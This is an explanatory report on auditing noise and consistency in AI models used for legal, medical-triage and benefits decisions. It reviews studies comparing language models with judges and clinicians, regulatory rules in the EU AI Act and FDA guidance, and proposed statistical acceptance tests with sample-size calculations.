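Whether an AI is as consistent as human professionals also depends on which kind of inconsistency the auditor measures. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both would look very consistent in an audit of repeated runs, but a client who asked GPT-5 and a client who asked Claude would get opposite advice about 96% of the time.

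The human benchmark should also account for checks on individual judgment. A judge has clerks, and the losing side can usually appeal. A model that replaced the whole process would have to be less noisy than the decisions left after those checks, which is harder than being less noisy than one unaided judge.

### Asking for more than parity

An organisation can often reduce a model's noise cheaply, for example by averaging several runs or prompts. Averaging human judgments means paying several people to read every file. If a hospital could cut its model's flip rate from 5% to 1% for a few cents per patient, its clinicians' flip rate of 20% would not justify leaving the model at 5%.

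The other argument for a stricter standard is that a model's errors affect everybody. This justifies concern about models, but it is a weak reason to demand more consistency, because a limit on noise doesn't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. If the concern is that all the models interpret a rule the same way, as they nearly did with the Thai bar-exam answers, an organisation needs stricter tests of accuracy and bias.

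A strict limit on noise can also do harm by delaying a useful system. If the hospital keeps relying on its clinicians' judgments for another year while it reduces the model's noise to 1%, its patients face 20% noise that year instead of 5%. Parity with clinicians is therefore a sensible minimum for noise when deciding whether to switch, provided the model is also at least as accurate, but reaching it is a poor reason to stop improving the model afterwards.

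### Federal judges against GPT-4o and GPT-5

Two experiments by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran test whether judges and models respond to the same things. In the first, they gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used with 31 federal judges. The four versions of the file varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

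As noted earlier, precedent swayed GPT-4o, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. Law students who had done the same exercise decided much as GPT-4o did. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran (2025) edited, describes their attempts to make the model act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

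This experiment identifies what influenced the decisions but doesn't measure noise. If every judge had favoured the sympathetic defendant to the same degree, the effect of sympathy could have been just as large without any noise.

The second experiment used a more technical question. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had asked 61 federal judges to decide a fictional car accident case in which the parties lived in one state and crashed in another. In half of the experiment, the court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a looser standard that here pointed to the parties' home state.

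GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, adds that the judges' outcomes were inconsistent and that some judges made factual or legal errors.

Judges could score 52% on a question with two possible answers by guessing, but also by agreeing completely. If they had all applied the law of the place of the accident, they would have been right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, so about half the time. This may be part of what happened. According to Spamann and Klerman's 2023 summary of *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, judges who should have used the looser standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. Even under the clear rule, judges' decisions were less predictable than the researchers expected.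 The 52% therefore reflects an unknown mixture of noise and a shared mistake.

The judges also showed no bias towards the more sympathetic party in this case, so it would be wrong to assume from the war-crimes appeal that sympathy generally sways them. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5. Judges can normally ask a clerk to research this kind of question, and GPT-5 may have seen the original study in training, since it was published before OpenAI released the model.

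### Discretion and identical files

Posner and Saran reason that GPT-4o decided like the students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, it must be the worse judge. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's paper as saying that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results.

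The comparison with students is the weaker of these arguments because experienced judges may be better than students overall but not in every respect. An experienced surgeon, similarly, may operate better than a trainee but wash their hands less often.

The point about bad results is much stronger, because nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. Katz and Zamir found that models didn't balance law against justice as people did. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. *AI and the Law*, a page about Katz's research, describes a related experiment on contracts in which people sometimes shared a loss with a business partner in genuine hardship, but GPT-4o almost never did. A model like this could be perfectly consistent and still get the unusual cases wrong.

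Discretion doesn't justify different outcomes for identical cases. If a defendant's illness is a good reason for a shorter sentence, it is a good reason whichever judge reads the file. A court could let its judges depart from sentencing guidelines whenever they saw fit and still want them to depart in the same cases.

Posner and Saran also mention that judges have different philosophies, which is harder to defend to someone who was assigned a harsher judge. The best defence is that disagreement exposes problems with the law and gives appeal courts questions to settle. But judges can object to a rule without changing the outcome for one litigant. When the law compels a bad result, Norton says, "I will hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote or asking the higher court to reconsider.

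Some of what looks like discretion is a private rule. Manchanda and colleagues found that the simple decision trees that fitted each Texas magistrate's bail decisions did much worse on other magistrates' cases. A magistrate who applies the same few questions to everyone isn't giving each defendant much individual attention, and the defendant's result depends on which magistrate hears the case.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review a study of bail in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous defendants. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting misconduct, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model keeps the judges'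 usual habits but drops their one-off departures from them, so those departures seem to have made outcomes worse on average.

Some judges use discretion well, applying it to facts that matter. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, some of the 62 judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

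Other objections to AI judges don't depend on noise. Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) summarises an argument by Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen that using language models in judging is politically illegitimate because it rules out human discretion. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that fluent text is not enough to make a legal interpretation legitimate. Posner said in the lecture that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". If these writers are right, even a perfectly consistent and accurate model shouldn't replace a judge, whatever a noise audit finds. But their arguments concern public authority, so they apply much less to an insurance quote or an X-ray.

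### Stable answers that are wrong

A small audit of legal decisions illustrates how little we can infer about accuracy from consistency. In *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, Ng, Reese and Zeneli (2025) gave two models the facts of 40 US Supreme Court cases and asked whether to rule for the first party. They repeated every case 20 times.

| Model | Average share of runs that gave the most common verdict | Verdicts that matched the Court's |
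| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 98.5% | 45% |

The first party had won 28 of the 40 cases, so a program that always ruled for the first party would have scored 70% with no noise and no knowledge of law.

The study has serious limits. It was a hackathon project using models from 2024. With only 40 cases, a score of 47.5% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 32% to 63%. The models had to print a verdict before giving any reasons, which may have made them more consistent and less accurate. They also saw only a short summary of each case, and the Court's decisions came from a panel that was often divided. These limits don't affect the main point, because a model that gives the same verdict 20 times out of 20 can still match the Court less than half the time.

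Newer models can have a similar problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict if the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of freedom of expression in 22 cases. With two of the three prompts, the model was 77% accurate, the same as always predicting a violation. With the third, it got one more case right.

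### What agreement with people can prove

When no court or later event establishes the right answer, researchers usually test a model against human labels. Those labels contain noise too, so agreement with them is limited evidence that the model is right. The table shows how often others would agree with an expert who makes the right yes-or-no decision 85% of the time.

| Who is compared with the expert | Their own accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
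| --- | --- | --- |
| A perfect model | 100% | 85% |
| A model whose errors are unrelated to the expert's | 90% | 78% |
| A second expert whose errors are unrelated to the first's | 85% | 74.5% |
| A model that copies all the expert's errors | 85% | 100% |

When models are scored on how often they agree with an expert, a perfect model can look worse than one that copies the expert's mistakes. A common test is whether a model agrees with the expert more than a second expert does. Both models can pass it, so passing doesn't show whether a model has better judgment or has just learned the expert's mistakes.

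Using more experts makes the benchmark less noisy. If three such experts vote and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time, so a perfect model would agree with it 94% of the time. The average sentence given by the 123 retired judges has very little noise for the same reason, though it may still be biased.

Raina and colleagues' study shows how noisy labels can make a result hard to interpret. Three law students and three models rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had argued each step of its legal analysis. The models agreed with each other much more than the students did (alpha 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

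The conclusion may be right, but a perfect grader would have had trouble matching these labels too. The highest correlation that a perfect grader can expect with a noisy label is the square root of the label's reliability. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, the reliability of the average of three is:

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

The ceiling is therefore about √0.23, or 0.48, and the best model's 0.33 is about two thirds of that. This estimate is rough because alpha isn't quite the reliability measure the formula requires.

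Raina and colleagues call the students' low alpha an artefact. Almost every rating was near the top of the five-point scale, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. This is a fair defence of the students, but it also weakens the finding on the correlation between students and models, because a narrow range of ratings lowers that too.

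### Whether people accept consistent machines

A system may be consistent and accurate and still be unacceptable to the people it judges. In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) argue that consistency is welcome in technical legal work but a drawback when a decision involves values. In surveys they compiled, 74% of lawyers used language models to review contracts, but 96% of legal professionals thought letting AI represent clients in court "goes too far". Among the public, 70% approved of AI in a supporting role, but only 2% highly trusted it with key decisions.

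These figures show that people are wary of AI in court, but not that consistency is the reason. The surveys asked different groups different questions, and people may object to AI because they expect it to make mistakes or because nobody would be accountable. Zhang and Xu cite 35% trust as evidence of low acceptance, but their table lists that figure as trust in the judicial system, so it may reflect views of existing courts more than views of AI. Researchers could test this better by describing two equally accurate systems, one noisier than the other, and asking people which they would rather face.

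### When a person decides with AI advice

Most proposals for using AI in courts and hospitals leave the final decision to a person. The noise that matters is therefore the noise in decisions people make with the model's help, which can be high even if the model is perfectly consistent.

Suppose judges' sentences for a case have noise of 2 years, and a tool recommends the same sentence to all of them. Each judge follows the recommendation with probability *f*, regardless of what they would have decided alone, and otherwise ignores it. If the gap is the distance between the recommendation and the judges' usual average, then:

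noise of the pair² = (1 − *f*) × judges' noise² + *f*(1 − *f*) × gap²

If *f* is 70% and the gap is 1 year, noise falls from 2 years to about 1.2. If the gap is 5 years, noise rises to about 2.5, because some defendants get the tool's sentence while others get a judge's very different one.

More noise doesn't always mean more error. If the tool's recommendation in the second example is exactly right, the judges' mean squared error without the tool is 5² + 2², or 29. With the tool, 70% of the sentences have no error and the mean squared error falls to 8.7. An organisation that looked only at noise would reject the tool even though it removed most of the error.

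Judges override risk scores in systematic ways. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research in Virginia, where judges varied widely in whether they followed a risk score, and they sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Their overrides also did some good, because following the tool would have led to longer sentences for young people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is more pessimistic, and argues that discretion is unlikely to correct faulty risk scores because judges often override them in punitive and racially biased ways.

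Judges who follow a tool equally often can disagree with each other a lot or not at all. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time and made wrong decisions about as often as without it. If the recommendation is yes or no, two judges who each override the tool in 30% of cases would never disagree if they overrode it in the same cases. They would disagree 42% of the time if they chose independently, and 60% if their choices never overlapped. The tool would reduce noise in the first situation and could easily increase it in the other two.

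Language models may influence judges more than risk scores do, because they give an argument as well as a number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in one laboratory study the advice changed only 7% of people's predictions. But Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that uncertain judges may rely on a language model in hard cases, where it is also more likely to fail. They add that a chat window hides how much the model's output varies.

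To audit professionals working with AI advice, an organisation can randomly divide them into two groups, give both groups the same files, and show the AI's advice to only one. Comparing the scatter in the two groups' decisions shows whether the advice makes them more consistent. If professionals would each get a fresh run of the model at work, those in the advised group should too, because otherwise the audit would leave out the noise that differences between runs add to their decisions.

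## How much consistency high-stakes use should require

An organisation that has measured a model's noise still has to decide how much of it to accept. The main European and American rules don't set a numerical limit, so for now each organisation has to set its own.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act applies strict requirements to uses it classes as high-risk. These uses, listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, triaging emergency patients, grading students, pricing health insurance and helping judges apply the law to the facts of a case.

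*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". That level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the Commission's *Recital 74* page.

In Article 15 of the EU AI Act, "consistently" could mean that a system's accuracy stays the same from month to month, or that the same person would get the same decision each time. The words "in those respects" favour the first meaning, because they refer back to accuracy and robustness. A system that decides 90% of cases correctly every month, but a different 90% on each run, would then comply. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. This is a better basis for limiting how often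 decisions change between runs, but it is no more precise. Providers have to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to state how often its decisions change. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The wording of its consistency requirement hasn't changed, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows. The delay is partly due to late technical standards, which are the most likely place for a numerical limit to appear.

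Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office could therefore keep using an older system for two years and eight months after the rules take effect for new ones.

In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. It recommends that manufacturers set performance criteria before they test a device, give confidence intervals for every estimate and report results for subgroups such as age, sex and severity of disease. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the draft also mentions studies of repeatability and reproducibility, both of which Shyr and colleagues measured in language models. The draft sets no pass mark for either, and it isn't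 binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise the guidance within the 2027 fiscal year and to draft separate advice on generative AI.

That advice would cover language models, which the agency has barely begun to regulate. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) had issued a discussion paper in August asking for comments on how to assess such devices. The law firm Katten explains that requirements would increase with a device's clinical significance and its autonomy, and that a "competency assessment" would combine benchmarks with confirmation in clinical use. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the idea comes from how doctors qualify (*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating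 GenAI devices*). But doctors usually answer each exam question only once, so an assessment modelled on medical exams would also need to repeat questions to measure noise.

Keller and colleagues' report for NIST, the US standards agency, is a guide to statistical methods and doesn't set a pass mark either.

### Three tests that do use numbers

Exam organisations have used software to grade essays for decades. The best-known rules come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service, a large American exam organisation. Two people grade the same essays, and the software has to meet three conditions:

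- Its agreement with a human grader is at least 0.70, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.
- That agreement is no more than 0.10 below the agreement between the two people.
- Its average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

Essay-scoring software of that period normally gave an essay the same score every time, so the rules don't test repeated runs. A language model could meet all three conditions and still be very inconsistent from run to run. Suppose the two people agree at 0.80 and the model agrees with each of them at 0.70. If we treat these figures as correlations, each is the product of two graders' correlations with the essay's true quality. If all the model's errors were random, its scores on two runs would correlate at 0.70² / 0.80, or about 0.61. If scores followed a bell curve and the pass mark were the average,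 29% of essays would pass on one run and fail on the other. The two people would disagree about passing an essay about 20% of the time.

Another kind of test measures whether agreement within a group changes when a model replaces one of its members. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for people who had labelled the same items, then recalculated it after replacing each person in turn with a language model.

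They judged the change in alpha with an equivalence test, which the model passes only if the data show that any change is smaller than a set tolerance. A small sample makes this test harder to pass, whereas in an ordinary significance test it can make a model appear no different from people. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on fact-checked political statements (p = 0.155). For the political statements, the data couldn't rule out a difference between the model and people, but failing the test doesn't prove there was one.

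A replacement test is too easy to pass when people hardly agree with each other, as often happens with matters of taste. If a group's alpha is close to zero, replacing one member with a model that answers at random would barely change that alpha.

A bad replacement can also be harder to detect in a large group. Suppose people agree with each other at 0.60 on average, but the model agrees with them at only 0.40. In a group of three, the model belongs to two of the three pairs, and average agreement falls to about 0.47. In a group of ten, it belongs to only 9 of the 45 pairs, and average agreement falls to 0.56. If the audit tolerates a drop of 0.05, the model would fail in the group of three but could pass in the group of ten.

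Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, instead tested whether models fell within or beyond the human range. Three people and 54 models scored 1,994 answers by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers first rejected models whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score. For the rest, they calculated:

z = (model's average kappa with the people − people's average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

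Twenty-three models were classed as "human-like" (*z* between −1 and 1) and four as "super-consistent" (*z* above 1).

"Super-consistent" is a misleading name, because this kappa measures how well a model agrees with people, not whether it repeats its own answers. The four models with this label weren't far ahead of the others. One had a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5, which counted as human-like, had 0.806. This was possible because the human figures in the formula varied slightly from model to model. With a boundary of 1.5 instead of 1, no model would have been super-consistent. Han and colleagues warn that the pattern could mean that a model oversimplifies complex judgments.

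The human range also rests on only three pairs of people, so one unusual person can widen it and make the test more lenient. If the three kappas are 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, a model with a kappa of 0.58 falls outside the range. If one person often disagrees with the other two and the kappas are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50, the average is still 0.60, but a model with a kappa of 0.46 falls within the range.

A model that makes the same mistakes as people can pass all three tests, and none of the tests checks whether the model would decide the same case the same way twice.

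### A proposed acceptance test

A better test would limit how often decisions change and still include the comparison with people. The test below and all its numerical limits are proposals.

Before it sees any results, the organisation should work out how much harm a changed decision does, just as executives state their tolerance before a human noise audit. Suppose a hospital triages 20,000 patients a year and the model's decisions flip in 1% of cases. Whenever two runs disagree about whether a patient is an emergency, one of them is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the flip rate. The hospital should expect at least 100 wrong decisions a year. It can then ask whether that is acceptable and how many would be missed emergencies.

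It then sets one limit for repeated runs and another for equivalent prompts. With a single combined limit, a model that never changed its answer to a repeated prompt could be as sensitive to wording as the whole limit allowed. The limit for equivalent prompts can be slightly looser because experts sometimes approve two wordings that aren't quite equivalent, which makes some changes in decisions reasonable.

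Borderline cases need a separate test because a low average flip rate can hide frequent flips among them. The organisation can define borderline cases by their facts, such as an income within 5% of the legal limit, or by disagreement among professionals. It shouldn't define them as the cases where the model's decision flips, because the remaining cases would then look stable however inconsistent the model was.

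At least two professionals should independently decide the same sample of the files the model decides. The model passes this part if its decisions across different prompts and runs disagree with each other no more often than the professionals' decisions do. A hundred files may be enough for a rough comparison. If the professionals disagree on 20 of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. This part sets only a minimum for the reasons in the previous section, so the model also has to meet the fixed limits.

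A model that denied every application would pass every test described so far. The organisation also needs cases with known right answers, and it should count errors in each direction separately, since a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary ambulance. It should compare error rates and flip rates between groups of people. The FDA's recommendations on subgroups, confidence intervals and criteria set in advance would work well here.

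Finally, the organisation repeats the test whenever the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes. For medical devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is a useful precedent. The law firm Knobbe explains that such a plan describes how a manufacturer will modify a device and assess the modifications. An organisation that rents a model may not hear about every change, so it could also rerun a fixed set of old files each month. Katten mentions a similar concern in the FDA's discussion paper, which considers monitoring the general-purpose model on which a manufacturer's product is built.

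The organisation should also count the decisions that an update changes and have someone read a sample of them before the new version goes live.

### How many cases the test needs

A test that finds no flips doesn't prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true flip rate is *f*, the chance of finding no flips in *n* independent cases is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

A model with a flip rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of showing no flips in 300 cases, and a higher flip rate makes that result even less likely. Observing no flips in 300 cases therefore supports an upper 95% confidence limit of about 1% on the flip rate. When there are no flips, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate limit.

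In Xiao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-5.5 contradicted itself on one of 150 respiratory questions (0.7%). The upper 95% confidence limit is 3.1%, so the result can't establish a rate below 1%. Even with no contradictions, the upper limit would have been 2%. Two pairs of answers had a major change in urgency, which gives an upper limit of 4.1%. The researchers chose 150 questions to estimate how often answers were acceptable, not how often they changed.

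The table shows how many cases an auditor needs to support different limits. Each case contributes one pair of decisions.

| Flips in the test | Cases for a 1% limit | Cases for a 2% limit | Cases for a 5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 149 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 236 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 313 | 124 |
| 3 | 773 | 386 | 153 |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. Someone who kept adding cases until the results fit a row would have more than a 5% chance of passing a model that was over the limit.

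The test in the top row needs the fewest cases, but it fails many good models. A model with a flip rate of only 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one flip in 299 cases. With 773 cases and up to three flips allowed, the same model passes 99% of the time. Running a model twice on 773 files costs little, so the larger test is usually worth it.

The cases also have to be independent. Thirty cases with ten pairs of runs each make 300 pairs, but they aren't nearly as informative as 300 different cases. Suppose 2% of cases are unstable and their decisions flip half the time, which gives an overall flip rate of 1%. A sample of 30 cases would contain none of the unstable ones 55% of the time, and more runs on those 30 cases would then never reveal the problem. Using slightly altered copies of the same file as extra cases has the same weakness.

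### Limits for triage and for benefits

The table applies the test to two decisions, using proposed limits. For each percentage, the test's upper 95% limit must not exceed the figure shown.

| | Emergency triage | Benefits decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a flip | Any change into or out of the emergency level | Any change between a grant and a denial |
| Repeated runs, clear cases | 1% | 2% |
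| Equivalent prompts, clear cases | 2% | 2% |
| Borderline cases | 10%, after taking the most urgent of three answers | The model may grant but not deny |
| Most important error | Missed emergencies | Wrongful denials |

Triage gets the stricter limit for repeated runs because the harm from a missed emergency may be irreversible. The definition of a flip is also strict. Xiao and colleagues used five levels of urgency and counted a change as major if it was at least two levels, or if it was between emergency care and home or routine care. But a patient with a blood clot in the lungs could die after a change of just one level, from immediate emergency care to an appointment later that day.

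Taking the most urgent of three answers makes missed emergencies much rarer. If each run misses a particular emergency 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. The method also causes more false alarms, because a mild case that one run in ten calls an emergency would be labeled an emergency 27% of the time. It does little about consistent mistakes. If each run misses an emergency 95% of the time, all three still miss it 86% of the time.

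In this test, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated some emergencies and also made a major safety error in 3.3% of its first answers. These errors would have been a bigger problem than inconsistency. Xiao and colleagues conclude that none of the three models should determine emergency triage independently.

A 2% limit for repeated runs is easier to defend for benefits decisions, because a wrongly denied applicant can appeal and may receive the missing payments later. But in an office with 100,000 applications a year, a 2% flip rate still means at least 1,000 wrong decisions, and some of the people affected won't appeal or won't be able to pay the rent while they wait.

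For benefits decisions, the limit on inconsistency across equivalent prompts is at least as strict as the limit across repeated runs. This is because applicants describe their circumstances in their own words, and sensitivity to wording could disadvantage those who write in a second language.

Benefits offices also have more time than emergency departments, so a caseworker can decide every borderline denial without putting anyone's life at risk. The office would also need to limit wrongful grants, which cost public money.

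### Sending unstable cases to a person

An office can find many of its unstable cases by running each file three times and sending it to a caseworker if the answers differ. If each run grants an application with probability *p*, the chance that three runs disagree is:

1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³

Suppose 10,000 of the office's 100,000 applications are borderline and each run grants them with a probability of 0.7. On the other 90,000, each run gives the usual answer 99.9% of the time. Caseworkers would review about 6,300 borderline applications and 270 clear ones. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours a year, the work of roughly two full-time caseworkers. The other 3,700 borderline applications would get three identical answers by chance and so get no review, even though the model was just as uncertain about them.

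Review reduces noise only if the caseworkers are fairly consistent themselves. The table shows how often one of these borderline applications would get a different result if it went through the whole process twice.

| Process | Share of caseworkers who would grant it | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | No caseworker | 42% |
| Majority of three runs | No caseworker | 34% |
| Three runs, with review if they disagree | 50% | 45% |
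| Three runs, with review if they disagree | 70% | 34% |
| Three runs, with review if they disagree | 95% | 11% |

If caseworkers are as divided as the model, review gives the same flip rate as a majority vote but costs the office two extra salaries. If caseworkers are evenly split, the process is noisier than a single run without review.

Caseworkers who disagree with one another may still make better decisions than the model, because they can phone an applicant and ask for a missing document. But the office can't assume that decisions are consistent because a person approved them. It should run a noise audit on its reviewers with the same borderline files, and have them read each file before they see the model's answers so that they don't just defer to it.

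For cases with serious consequences, two caseworkers could decide independently and a third could settle any disagreement. If 90% of caseworkers would grant an application, this procedure lowers the flip rate from 18% to about 5%. Each file then needs 2.18 readings on average, so the office would need more than four full-time caseworkers instead of two.

Emergency departments have less time for this. If a model's answers disagree about a patient, staff can treat the patient as an emergency until a nurse assesses them. The hospital then needs enough nurses to assess these patients quickly, because false alarms would otherwise delay care for real emergencies.

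Reviewing only unstable cases never catches a mistake that the model makes every time. An office should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous decisions. If the model misapplies a rule in 2% of them, a sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, but the caseworker who reads that file still has to recognise it.
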